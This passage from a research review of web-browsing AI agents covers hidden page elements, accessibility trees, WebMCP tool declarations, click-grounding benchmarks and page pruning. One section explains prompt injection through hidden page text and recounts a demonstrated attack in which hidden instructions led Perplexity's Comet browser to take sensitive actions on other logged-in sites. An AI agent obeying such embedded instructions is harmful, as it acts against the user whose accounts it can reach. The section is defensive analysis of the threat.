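The count also leaves out many partial failures, because a scenario counted as successful if 80% of its steps worked. When Pasupuleti and colleagues required every step to work, the success rate fell to 71%. About 50 scenarios therefore had at least one failed step, but the breakdown of causes covers only about 12 of them. A hidden element that broke a single step might not appear in that breakdown.

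### What the model reads and the user never sees

HTML contains a lot of material that the browser does not display, such as the locker number field in the example order form. Pages may also contain closed menus, messages for errors that have not occurred, developers' comments, and a second copy of the navigation for phone screens. An agent that tries to use a hidden element usually gets a grounding error.

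Sites that receive automated spam sometimes add a decoy form field that people cannot see, and assume a program sent any submission that has it filled in. An agent that completes every field it reads could have a legitimate submission rejected.

The accessibility tree filters out some text that users can't see, but not white text on a white background or text placed beyond the edge of the screen. Developers sometimes use off-screen text to give people with screen readers extra explanations. The tree also takes names from labels that never appear on screen, so a button that shows "Buy" could have a different name in the tree.

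Software can check for hidden targets before it acts. Pasupuleti and colleagues score each generated script from 0 to 100, deducting points for patterns such as clicking an invisible element or filling in a read-only field. The model rewrites scripts that score below 60. They estimate that this check catches about 85% of the scripts that would otherwise fail. But adding it raised overall success only from 81% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

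Hidden text is a security weakness as well as a source of mistakes. A model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as text and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from content. Someone who can put text on a page may therefore be able to influence the agent, an attack called prompt injection. If the text is invisible, the user cannot notice it.

The damage can spread beyond that page because an agent often works in a browser where the user is logged in to email, shopping and banking sites. The origin rule stops a script on one site from reading another site, but it does not stop an agent that opens both sites for the user. Vardanyan describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but instructions hidden in the page led Comet to take sensitive actions on other sites.

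Removing text that the user cannot see would solve only part of this problem, because a visible comment or product review can also carry instructions. Vardanyan argues that filters lower the chance of an attack succeeding without ruling it out, and that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank account. He recommends that ordinary code, not the model, set the limits on what an agent may do. Pasupuleti and colleagues run their agent in an isolated container, which limits the damage an attack can do, but they say they have no principled defence for the model's reasoning.

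### Labelling controls properly

Website developers can fix several of these gaps with ordinary HTML. On the order form, they could make these changes:

```html
<button aria-label="Clear discount code"><svg>...</svg></button>

<select id="speed" aria-describedby="speed-help">...</select>
<p id="speed-help">Express is available on weekdays only</p>

<button>Continue</button>
```

The `aria-label` attribute names the icon button, and `aria-describedby` links the help text to its menu wherever the text sits in the document. Replacing the clickable `<div>` with a real `<button>` gives it a role, and lets people reach it with the keyboard. The browser can then produce a more useful tree:

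```
a9  button "Clear discount code"
a5  combobox "Delivery speed" description="Express is available on weekdays only"
a10 button "Continue"
```

The same changes help people who use screen readers. They don't help much with a canvas, which has no inner elements to label, or with an agent whose software never reads inside frames or shadow DOMs.

Good markup also does not ensure that an agent can use a page the way a screen reader user does. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, CHI 2026) reports results on 60 everyday Windows tasks, 12 of them on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the tasks with a mouse and keyboard, but 41.7% with the keyboard alone. On the web tasks, its success rate fell from 83.3% to 50%.

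Eight blind and low-vision people completed 84.6% of the same tasks, and 92.7% of the web tasks, without a mouse. The tasks were mostly possible that way, but the agent was bad at them. It often lost track of which window had keyboard focus, especially after a dialog opened, and kept typing into the wrong one. When it made a mistake, it tended to repeat a long sequence of key presses or start again, whereas the participants usually corrected the last step.

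The experiment limited the agent's actions, but the agent still received full screenshots in the keyboard-only condition, even though a screen reader was running. The results therefore do not show how well agents work from an accessibility tree. The researchers also did not compare well-labelled pages with badly labelled ones.

### Declaring tools that agents can call

A site can also let agents bypass its buttons. WebMCP is a draft web standard that allows a page to declare tools, which are functions that an agent can call directly. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for connecting models to software on servers. According to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, Google's Chrome team released an early preview on 10 February 2026. On the example site, the shop could declare a tool for the whole order:

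```js
navigator.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "place_order",
  description: "Order the items in the basket",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      discount_code: { type: "string" },
      delivery_speed: { type: "string", enum: ["Standard", "Express"] }
    },
    required: ["delivery_speed"]
  },
  execute: async (input) => { /* the shop's own code */ }
});
```

The agent would then make one call, with "SPRING10" and "Express" as inputs, instead of taking five actions. It would not have to tell the two "Apply" buttons apart or work out how to enter the frame. InfoQ (2026) explains that without such a tool, an agent has to work out what each button does and often where to click, and that an advertisement that loads late can shift the layout and break the sequence.

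The agent can still choose the wrong tool or supply the wrong delivery speed. Prompt injection also remains a risk, because the model reads tool descriptions that the user normally does not see.

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a similar idea that does not depend on the site's cooperation. Their "web verb" is a function with defined inputs and outputs that performs one operation on a website, either by calling the site's own programming interface or by running a prepared sequence of clicks. Their Google Maps verb takes a starting point and a destination, fills in both fields, selects driving, and returns the time, distance and route.

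The agent writes a short program that combines such verbs. In one example, a user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by total distance to a set of museums. The program looped over every hotel and museum and added up the distances. A browser agent given the same request did not calculate those sums.

Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and report that all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tested succeeded. They were arguing for the approach, not presenting a controlled comparison, and they built the verbs, chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. Verbs that wrap a page can also break when the page changes. The Google Maps example finds the travel time by searching for a class name, `Fk3sm`, that Google could change at any time. But a developer can repair the verb once, whereas without it every agent would have to work out the new page for itself.

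In the WindTunnel test of August 2026, nekuda compared WebMCP tools with three ways of operating the page itself. The run had 49 tasks and 2,352 attempts. The ranges below cover different models and agent software:

| How the agent worked | Successful attempts | Median cost per task | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP tools | 97–98% | $0.004–0.011 | 2,584–4,504 | 7–8 s |
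| DOM and screenshots | 94% | $0.091 | 44,715 | 24 s |
| Screenshots only | 86–91% | $0.020–0.108 | 16,315–46,347 | 23–45 s |
| Accessibility tree only | 84% | $0.026 | 14,541 | 22 s |

The savings were much larger than the gain in reliability, which was three or four percentage points over the best page-reading agent. The savings were greatest on the longest tasks because a page-reading agent has to reread the page at every step, while a tool returns a short result.

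On those longest tasks, WebMCP solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and agent, compared with 16 of 20 for the other methods. All five failures were on one task, buying a T-shirt through guest checkout, which also accounted for 21 of WebMCP's 25 failed attempts in the whole run. Two of the screenshot agents completed the purchase every time. The published results include no explanation, but the WebMCP runs ended after 12 to 23 seconds and the others took at least 83, so the shop's tools may not have covered the full checkout. If so, an agent would need to use the page itself whenever a site's tools are incomplete.

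The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it offers a WebMCP plug-in, which appears in the *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* (2026). No independent team seems to have repeated the test. Farolino (2026), who works on the WebMCP proposal, cites tests by outside developers that found WebMCP "3-8x cheaper" and "4-5x faster" than operating the page, but these are second-hand figures from an advocate. *webMCP* (2025), a proposal that reports using 67.6% fewer tokens, is a different design with the same name, so it does not test the draft standard.

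The nearest independent check on WindTunnel's savings is *The Tool Illusion* (2026), which tested three agent frameworks on WebArena. Its tools did not come from the websites, and language models wrote some of them. Tools generally increased token use. Hybrid-Agent, which had a very large tool library, needed more steps with tools than without. SkillWeaver needed about the same number, and only WALT, which had a few fairly simple tools per site, needed fewer. WindTunnel's savings may therefore depend on each site offering a small set of tools that fit the tasks well.

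It is still undecided whether WebMCP will become a standard. Google and Microsoft lead the design, according to W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a page by the Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for the web standards body W3C. Some of the group's members have asked why the proposal doesn't instead add more meaning to HTML, so that agents could do everything through the normal page. Farolino replied that Apple's Siri controls Mac apps through declared actions even though those apps already have good accessibility information, and he asked the group for evidence that richer HTML would work as well.

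Frames complicate this approach too. In May, according to W3C minutes (2026), the group planned to change how a page registers a tool, because communication with cross-origin frames is delayed and the page has to be told about failures. Later minutes (W3C, 2026) show that the group had not finished its security, privacy and accessibility reviews by 20 August. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026) had already announced in April that agents using the company's hosted browsers could find and call these tools.

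## How much do size, layering and look-alike controls raise the error rate?

Real websites combine large size, layers and repeated controls, so it is hard to tell which one caused a task to fail. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin et al., 2026) makes the causes easier to separate by testing agents on one control at a time, such as a date picker or a table filter.

### One control at a time

The benchmark covers 97 types of control in 14 families, with 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in all. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions, and Claude Code turned each one into a working web page. Nearly all the pages use one of three popular libraries of ready-made controls: Ant Design, MUI and Mantine. A person completed every task twice, confirming that each was possible. In the shorter of the two recordings, the person needed a median of two actions and an average of 4.8 seconds.

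One task shows three small, similar-looking tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros, then click that table's own "Apply" button. In an accessibility tree, such a page might look like this (the references are invented):

```
group "Orders"
   b1  combobox "Payment status"
   b2  combobox "Currency"
   b3  button "Apply filters"
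group "Invoices"
   b4  combobox "Payment status"
   b5  combobox "Currency"
   b6  button "Apply filters"
group "Payouts"
   b7  combobox "Payment status"
   b8  combobox "Currency"
   b9  button "Apply filters"
```

An agent that uses `b1` instead of `b4` makes a wrong-instance error. An agent that fills in `b4` and `b5` but never clicks `b6` has chosen the right filters without applying them. A program in the page checks the final state and passes the task only if the Invoices table has both filters applied and the other two tables are unfiltered.

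Each agent attempted the tasks in up to four modes. In tree mode, it received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and named its target by reference. In marks mode, it received a screenshot with a numbered box around each interactive element, and named its target by number. In pixel mode, it received only the screenshot and clicked at coordinates. These three modes share the same software, so differences between them come from what the agent sees and how it names a target.

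The fourth mode, Browser-Use, runs the browser-use framework described earlier, with a screenshot and a text form of the DOM. It is less directly comparable because it can perform up to four actions per step, which allows up to 80 actions within the 20-step limit instead of 20.

These are the percentages of tasks passed:

| Model | Tree | Marks | Pixels | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
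| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | – | 12.6 | – |

GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks with the tree and 48.9% with pixels, where it had to click at coordinates, so its failure rate tripled. The stronger models' scores fell much less, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels than with the tree. Adding numbered boxes to the pixels raised GPT-5 mini's score by 29.6 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 6.8. Guan and colleagues suggest that the boxes add clutter for models that can already click accurately.

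Total scores were fairly stable. When the researchers ran 278 of the tasks a second time with four of the models, no score changed by more than 1.4 points. Results on individual tasks were less stable. GPT-5 mini got the same score in pixel mode both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

In pixel mode, GPT-5 mini passed 48.9% of tasks, but only 19.0% in as few steps as the person had used.

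### Clutter, spacing and layers

The task descriptions also set eight features of the scene around the control. One was clutter, meaning how much other material surrounds it, and another was spacing. Averaged over the models, pass rates changed as follows:

| Feature of the page | Pixels | Tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium clutter | −14.3 points | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Compact spacing | −13.6 points | −4.5 points | not given |

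GPT-5.4's best mode depended on clutter. On uncluttered pages, it passed 86.1% of tasks with pixels and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with medium clutter, it passed 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree. Its failure rate with pixels nearly doubled, from 13.9% to 27.4%, while its failure rate with the tree stayed about the same.

Guan and colleagues' cluttered pages carry different tasks from their uncluttered ones, and GPT-5.2 Pro was instructed to create hard tasks partly by adding clutter. The same models had steady results on the same tasks in tree mode, which suggests that the cluttered tasks were not much harder in other ways. But a task that also needed very precise clicking would hurt pixel agents more, which may account for some of the 14.3 points.

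For layering, the evidence comes from ratings. GPT-5.2 Pro rated each task on seven kinds of difficulty before Claude Code built the page, and the researchers calculated how closely each rating followed the agents' failure rate. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Five of the seven ratings bear on page structure or on aiming at a target:

| Rated difficulty | Tree | Pixels | Browser-Use |
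|---|---|---|---|
| Precision the task requires | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Finding and hitting the target | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Number of competing options | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Depth and layering | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Telling similar instances apart | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The paper's main text gives the pixel figure for depth and layering as 0.41, but its full table gives 0.29. The table has 0.41 in its precision row, so the number in the main text was probably copied from the wrong row. The figure for Browser-Use is 0.05 in both places.

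These relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, about 8% for pixel agents (0.29²) and 0.25% for Browser-Use (0.05²). The ratings also overlap, since a date picker that opens in several layers tends to have small buttons too, and simple correlations cannot separate the effects of layering and button size.

The results by family also suggest that a dialog alone is not much of an obstacle. Dialogs, drawers, tooltips and similar overlays were among the easiest controls in the benchmark. These are average pass rates for six models, without UI-TARS:

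| Family | Tree | Marks | Pixels | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays | 91.0 | 88.6 | 80.7 | 96.4 |
| Date and time | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 83.4 |
| Sliders and other precise input | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Drag and drop | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 29.7 |

Browser-Use is the best mode overall, but it came last on drag and drop, even with its extra steps. Its actions work on DOM elements and cannot reproduce a real drag across the screen, such as moving a card between columns on a task board. Marks mode did nearly as badly, possibly because the column that receives a card is not interactive and so gets no number.

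Several of the controls that agents found hardest are easy for people. Agents resized a table column correctly in only 24.4% of attempts and moved a divider between two panes in 38.3%, though a person needed fewer than two actions for either. On these pages, the precision a control required predicted failure better than any other rating, including depth and layering.

### Why the agents failed

Guan and colleagues sorted the failed runs by main cause in two ways. First, they applied fixed rules to 8,864 failed runs by five models in the tree, marks and pixel modes. The rules assign a default cause to each type of control, then check the log for evidence of a different one, such as whether the agent ever touched the target. Second, GPT-5.4 read the full log and screenshots of 2,752 failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and chose a cause for each.

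| Main cause | Rules, five models | GPT-5.4's reading, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Could not set a slider or meter to the right value | 20.2% | no such category |
| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Never confirmed the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Missed the target or chose the wrong instance | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeated actions without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Did not know how the control works | 9.6% | 24.1% |
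| Dragging failed | 4.3% | no such category |
| Chose a wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

Part of the gap between 11.2% and 31.6% comes from the categories used. GPT-5.4 had no category for slider calibration or failed drags, which account for 24.5% of failures under the rules, so it had to put those cases in other categories. Spreading them evenly would have raised the wrong-target share only to about 15%. Counting every slider failure as a missed target would have raised it to 31.4%, almost exactly the 31.6% it reported. The second method also covers only one model, which was much worse at clicking by coordinates than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

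Both figures include clicks that missed their target, so neither measures wrong-instance errors alone. A miss can also cause a wrong-instance error. In one run, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. It aimed slightly too high and moved "Admin", the row above. It later moved "Editor" as well but never put "Admin" back, so the task failed.

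In another run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It chose the right one of three meters, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The model kept missing and ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%. A text field for the value would have avoided the problem.

The labels are uncertain. When the researchers asked a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to try to refute the diagnoses of 20 selected failures, it changed five of them. The most common visible symptom was the agent repeating an action at the end of the run, which happened in 55.8% of failed runs. This occurred in all the categories, so the agent was usually repeating itself because it was stuck for some other reason.

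Layering appears indirectly in this table, when an agent loses a temporary state. The agent has typically opened a menu or editor, or made a selection, and then done something that closed or cleared it before the change took effect. A tree lists a menu's options but does little to show that clicking elsewhere will close the menu.

### Near-identical items

Agents that click on screenshots usually fail by clicking the wrong element, not empty space. *ConClick* (2026), a method for training models to tell a target from its distractors, examined 50 combinations of model and test set. Clicks on the wrong element accounted for 64% to 95% of wrong answers, whereas random clicks would have landed on a wrong element less than half the time. The largest group of errors was on elements far from the target, so poor aim probably explains few of them. Different models also tended to choose the same wrong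 elements, which suggests that something about those elements attracts clicks.

For agents that read text, the best evidence comes from websites that Yin and colleagues altered. Their most common change was to add decoys: extra products, posts, orders or notifications that closely resemble the task's target. Decoys share at least one prominent attribute with the target, such as price, rating or sender, so the agent cannot find it with a single sort or filter.

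In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value five-star product in a price range. The researchers had added several nearly identical five-star products, including a "Pro Edition" with a fake discount. Opus sorted the list by rating and bought the first result without comparing it with the others. It then reported that it had ordered the highest-rated item. All its clicks worked as intended, and the error was in its choice of product.

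The overall effect of decoys alone was small. Across the six text-reading agents, pass rates fell by an average of 25.6 points on the changes that Yin and colleagues classed as tests of grounding, most of which involved decoys. But many of those tasks also included a fault such as a false confirmation from the server. The researchers compared tasks by what had been altered:

| Change to the website | Drop in pass rate |
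|---|---|
| Decoys only | 4.8 points |
| Changes that silently fail to save | 51.5 points |
| Both | 57.1 points |

The table compares three different groups of tasks, so it does not prove what caused each drop, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran a controlled test of decoys and false confirmations, separately and together, on 60 tasks with three agents. The drop with both was 6.1 points larger than the two separate effects would predict, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 14.4, so the extra loss could be chance.

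The pass rate did not fall steadily when Yin and colleagues added more look-alike decoys. They point out that extra decoys also change the layout, the sorting and which item comes first. An agent that takes the first matching result, as Opus did, would pass or fail depending on that order. By contrast, as the number of initial save attempts the server ignored rose from zero to three, the pass rates of all three agents tested fell at every step.

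Some decoys may also make the instruction ambiguous. In the "cheapest item" task described earlier, the altered site adds a "Pro Edition", a refurbished version and a two-pack of the charging cable, all at the original cable's price of $7.99. The check accepts only the original, although nothing in the instruction favors it and the two-pack is arguably a better deal.

People also did worse on the grounding changes. On the second attempt, right after practising the same task, their pass rate fell by 15.6 points, compared with 5.7 points across all changes. This was their largest drop in any category, but it is based on at most 45 tasks.

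Researchers who score each click against one correct element can count harmless choices as errors. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) tested this by clicking about 1,000 points on each of 94 pages of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and about 700 on each page of a second application, Oscar, then comparing the result of each click with the box that marks the correct answer. For 15.1% of the 4,970 targets, a separate element did the same thing. Most of these were duplicate links, such as a user's name and picture, which open the same page. If the name is marked as correct, an agent that clicks the picture would get no credit.

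The two "Apply" buttons on the shop's example order form do different things. A measure of wrong-instance errors should distinguish such buttons from look-alike controls that do the same thing, but element accuracy, as researchers usually compute it, does not.

### Pages with many elements

Huq, Bigham and Martelaro (2023) ran an early test of page size in *What's important here?* They gave Claude 2 the HTML of real pages from Mind2Web and asked it to find the elements that mattered for a task. Claude 2 was notable at the time for accepting up to 100,000 tokens. They sorted 124 examples into five bands by number of HTML elements, and accuracy fell in the top band (about 3,249 to 3,962 elements).

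That result is weak evidence today. The top band had few examples, and the researchers reported its accuracy only in a chart. They also did not control for other differences between pages, and very long pages may come from more complicated sites. Claude 2 is also a very old model. In Enomoto and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, GPT-5.1 was about as likely to name a missing element when given a tree as when given HTML several times longer.

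Huq and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 sometimes described a nonexistent element by combining the number of one real element with the text of another. This error fits with reading a long list of similar lines. An agent that acted on that number would click a real element it had not meant to choose, which is a wrong-instance error.

They also had to decide how to score nested elements. On Walmart's site, for example, the search button contains a search icon as a separate element, and choosing either has the same effect. They gave credit for both by comparing the innermost elements under the agent's choice with those under the correct answer.

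### What short test pages can show

The pages in *ComponentBench* are much simpler than those on production sites. The control sits alone on a card in 64% of its tasks, has no clutter around it in 60%, and appears only once in 78%. The Mind2Web pages described earlier average about 2,500 nodes. The 0.2-point loss in tree mode therefore shows that a moderate amount of extra text around a control does little harm, but this may not hold for thousands of extra nodes.

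The benchmark's layers also work more reliably than those on real pages. The instructions to GPT-5.2 Pro ruled out invisible elements and overlapping items that trap clicks, so agents used dialogs and menus that worked as intended. They did not face obstructions like the backdrop that covers "Empty basket" on the example order form or the suggestion list that blocked Google's search button.

Other tests do little to fill this gap. Of the 963 changes that Yin and colleagues built into their websites, only three added an overlay that intercepts clicks and ten added an interrupting dialog. Their instructions also helped the text-reading agents by explaining that an `[OVERLAY]` label marks any dialog blocking the page and telling them to deal with it first. Enomoto and colleagues hypothesize that stronger models avoid intercepted clicks by working out from the HTML which elements overlap.

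GPT-5.2 Pro assigned the "depth and layering" rating before the page existed, and the rating describes steps such as opening a menu inside a dialog. Guan and colleagues later measured the finished pages by replaying each human recording and extracting 24 features, including target size, spacing and the number of stacked overlays. But the published correlations use the original ratings, and none of the 24 features is a control's depth in the DOM tree. The correlation of 0.29 for pixel agents therefore concerns menus and dialogs that open on top of one another, which a deeply nested page may not have.

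The tests support some conclusions about production sites, where the three libraries are widely used and agents will meet many of the same date pickers and tables. Errors on these controls also compound over a longer task, as on the order form. If a task required five such controls and the results were independent, GPT-5 mini would succeed about 40% of the time with the tree and about 3% with pixels. Guan and colleagues have not yet tested whether scores on single controls predict success on whole tasks.

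Scores also depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. *ComponentBench-Core* is a second set of 912 harder tasks, concentrated on the types of interaction that agents still got wrong. Working from pixels, GPT-5.4 mini passed 77.1% of the full set but 37.7% of this one. Claude Opus 4.6, the best pixel agent tested on it, passed 65.4%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may overstate how often current agents fail.

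### Nesting depth

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies nesting depth while keeping the page, controls and labels the same. On the example order form, researchers could wrap the discount field in five, ten or twenty extra `<div>` elements and record how often the agent still fills in the right field.

The effect of layering would be hard to isolate because every added container also lengthens the HTML, so a drop in accuracy could come from length. A comparison page would need the same amount of extra markup placed beside the field instead of around it. An agent that reads the accessibility tree might see no difference between the two pages, because the tree leaves out containers that have no role or name. To test such an agent, the containers would have to be named groups, like "Discount" and "Delivery", and those names could help it.

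The closest result dates from 2022. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022) tested a version of the language model T5 that its researchers had trained to navigate small artificial websites. They removed the closing tags from the HTML, which are what mark the end of each container:

```html
<!-- original -->
<div id="form"><div><input id="username"></div></div>

<!-- closing tags removed -->
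<div id="form"><div><input id="username">
```

The elements stayed in the same order with the same attributes, but the model could no longer tell where a container ended, and its success rate fell by 6%, to 45.4%. The model had evidently made some use of the nesting, although part of the loss may have come from seeing HTML unlike what it had trained on. Because the experiment removed the nesting, it cannot show whether deeper nesting is harder to follow.

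Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, come closer to varying depth on realistic pages. They built six versions each of a wiki, a news site and a shop, modelled on different eras of web design, and gave agents the same 231 goals in every version. The oldest versions have simpler HTML and accessibility trees, which Ishmam and Marino suggest can make them easier for agents that read text. But the versions also differ in layout, pop-up advertisements, search boxes and the steps needed to complete a task, so a difference in success between two versions cannot be attributed to depth.

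The design that best isolates a structural change belongs to Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*. In their test sites, one setting replaces a single control with another that does the same job, and the instruction and the success check stay the same. For example, the agent may have to choose a departure date from a pop-up calendar in one version and type it into a native date field in the other. For an agent *h* and a control *w*, they define the sensitivity to such a change as

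*Δ(h, w) = success on the original tasks − success on the same tasks with the control replaced*

A large gap would mean that the agent's success depends on how the developer built the control. Of the 87 altered tasks, 82 change exactly one control. The new control usually differs in layout and number of actions as well as DOM structure, so even this method would not isolate the effect of depth. It could if a developer added versions that differ only in their containers.

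Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published any values of *Δ*. Their leaderboard combines the original and altered tasks into one score for each of 24 pairings of model and agent software. On live websites, *CAP* (2026) found that the number of complex actions and visual judgements in a task did not consistently predict its score. It also found that a single step of certain kinds, such as reading a value off a chart, could make agents fail an otherwise simple task.

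## Does showing the agent less of the page reduce errors?

Pruning the page helps some models and harms others. Small models choose the right element far more often from a short list than from a whole page. Several stronger models completed more tasks when they read the full HTML, which contains information that a pruned page or an accessibility tree leaves out.

### The case for pruning

Early language models could not accept a whole page as input, so the Mind2Web researchers (2023) trained a small model to score each element's relevance to the task and passed only the highest-scoring elements to the language model. According to *Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (2026), WebArena's first GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents read a simplified accessibility tree. Accessibility trees have since become a common default.

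Current models accept much longer inputs, so the argument for showing them less of the page is now about distraction and cost rather than capacity. Gaur and Lane describe an agent that receives a tree of 20,000 to 80,000 tokens to type an address into an email field, when it only needs to know that the field is focused and empty. Experiments by Chung and colleagues support the idea that irrelevant text hurts agents, but they lengthened the record of past steps and did not change the page.

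Some text can go without any loss. An accessibility tree often repeats a control's name on the line below it:

```
a4  button "Apply"
       StaticText "Apply"
```

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) uses a fixed rule that deletes the second line if the first already contains its text. Every reference, role and level of nesting stays in place. Most methods remove much more than this. They have to guess which elements the agent will need, and a wrong guess hides the target. (The next section covers D2Snap and other methods that try to keep the page's hierarchy.)

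Gaur and Lane also want agents to read the page less often. In their design, a separate model call reads the full tree and returns only the relevant elements, and the agent plans several actions from that summary. The software requests a new summary only when the address changes, a new menu or dialog appears, an action fails, or the page changes for some reason other than the agent's action. Clicking the wrong "Apply" on the order form would probably not trigger a new summary. Gaur and Lane present the design as a sketch, without test results.

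### How Prune4Web picks 20 elements

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, avoid giving the full page to a language model at all. Their agent takes each step in five stages:

1. A planner model sees the task, a screenshot and the earlier steps, but no HTML. It writes one small sub-task, such as "click 'Apply' for the delivery speed".
2. A script in the browser keeps the elements that a user can operate, judging by their tags, roles, click handlers and styles. It drops elements that are invisible or covered. It also attaches plain text, such as a label, to the nearest control.
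3. A filter model reads the sub-task, without the page, and writes keywords with weights from 1 to 50.
4. A fixed scoring function compares the keywords with each element's text and attributes, and keeps the 20 elements with the highest scores.
5. A grounder model reads the sub-task and these 20 candidates, then names an element and an action.

If the script could read inside the frame of the example order form, the second stage would remove the hidden locker field and the covered "Empty basket" button, so the agent could no longer choose either.

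The score of an element *e* is

*score(e) = Σ w(k) · α(k, t) · β(t)*

The sum runs over every keyword *k* and every piece of text *t* that belongs to the element. Here *w* is the keyword's weight, *α* measures how well the keyword matches the text, and *β* depends on where the text comes from. Zhang and colleagues' paper gives the order of these multipliers but not their values. The values below come from a re-implementation by Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*:

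| Quality of the match | α | Source of the text | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text equals the keyword | 1.0 | Visible text | 1.0 |
| The text contains a keyword of several words | 0.8 | `aria-label`, placeholder, name, role | 0.8 |
| One word of the text matches | 0.6 | `class` and `id` | 0.5 |
| The spelling is similar | up to 0.4 | | |

Suppose that the sub-task is "click 'Apply' for the delivery speed", and that the filter model writes "Apply" with weight 40, "delivery" with weight 20 and "speed" with weight 10. Suppose also that the script has attached the label "Delivery speed" to the menu. Three elements of the order form then score as follows:

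| Element | "Apply" | "delivery" | "speed" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a7`, the delivery "Apply" | 40 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| `a4`, the discount "Apply" | 40 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| `a5`, the delivery menu | 0 | 20 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 12 | 10 × 0.6 × 1.0 + 10 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 11 | 23 |

The menu gets two amounts for "speed" because the word is in its label and is also its `id`.

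The right and wrong buttons both score 40 and reach the final list, so the grounder still needs the group names to tell them apart. Keyword pruning therefore does little to prevent this wrong-instance error.

The ranking also depends on the planner's wording. If the sub-task were "confirm the delivery speed" and the filter model wrote "confirm" instead of "Apply", both buttons would score 0. They would stay on the list for this form, which has fewer than 20 usable controls, but would probably be cut on a page with hundreds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching works poorly on icon buttons without text and that the method can miss clickable `<div>` elements.

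### What the rise from 46.8% to 88.28% measured

To test the last three stages separately, Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct sub-task for each of 1,101 recorded steps. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to choose an element from the original HTML, and it picked the right one in 46.8% of steps. Copies trained as the filter and the grounder together reached 88.28%. A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, also reached 88.28%, so choosing among 20 candidates does not seem to require a very capable model.

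The test favoured the method in two ways. GPT-4o wrote the sub-tasks with access to the correct answer, which probably brought their wording close to the target element's own text. The researchers also discarded any step for which GPT-4o's keywords failed to put the target in the top 20, so the test included only steps that keyword scoring could handle.

The baseline was also a small model. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pruned lists, where it reached 80.65%, but did not report its accuracy on unpruned HTML with the same sub-tasks. The rise therefore measures how much pruning helps a 3-billion-parameter model, and a model that handles long pages better would gain less.

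The grounder cannot choose an element that the filter has removed. This table shows how often the target was among the top-ranked elements, by the method that did the ranking:

| Ranking method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web's ranker | 51.1% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 97.2% |
| Keywords from GPT-4o | 51.4% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 85.6% |
| Keywords from the trained 0.5B model | 74.3% | 90.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

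With a list of 20, the trained keyword writer was hardly better than Mind2Web's older ranker. Its advantage was that it put the target nearer the top. GPT-4o, without special training, missed the target in about one step in seven, even on steps chosen because keywords could find it.

The full agent, which has to write its own sub-tasks, did much less well. On Mind2Web's test tasks, the version with separately trained models had an element accuracy of 42–46%. A version that trained one model for all the roles did better:

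| Test set | Mind2Web's 2023 agent | Prune4Web, one model |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| New websites | 42.0% | 50.2% |
| New subject areas | 42.1% | 49.2% |

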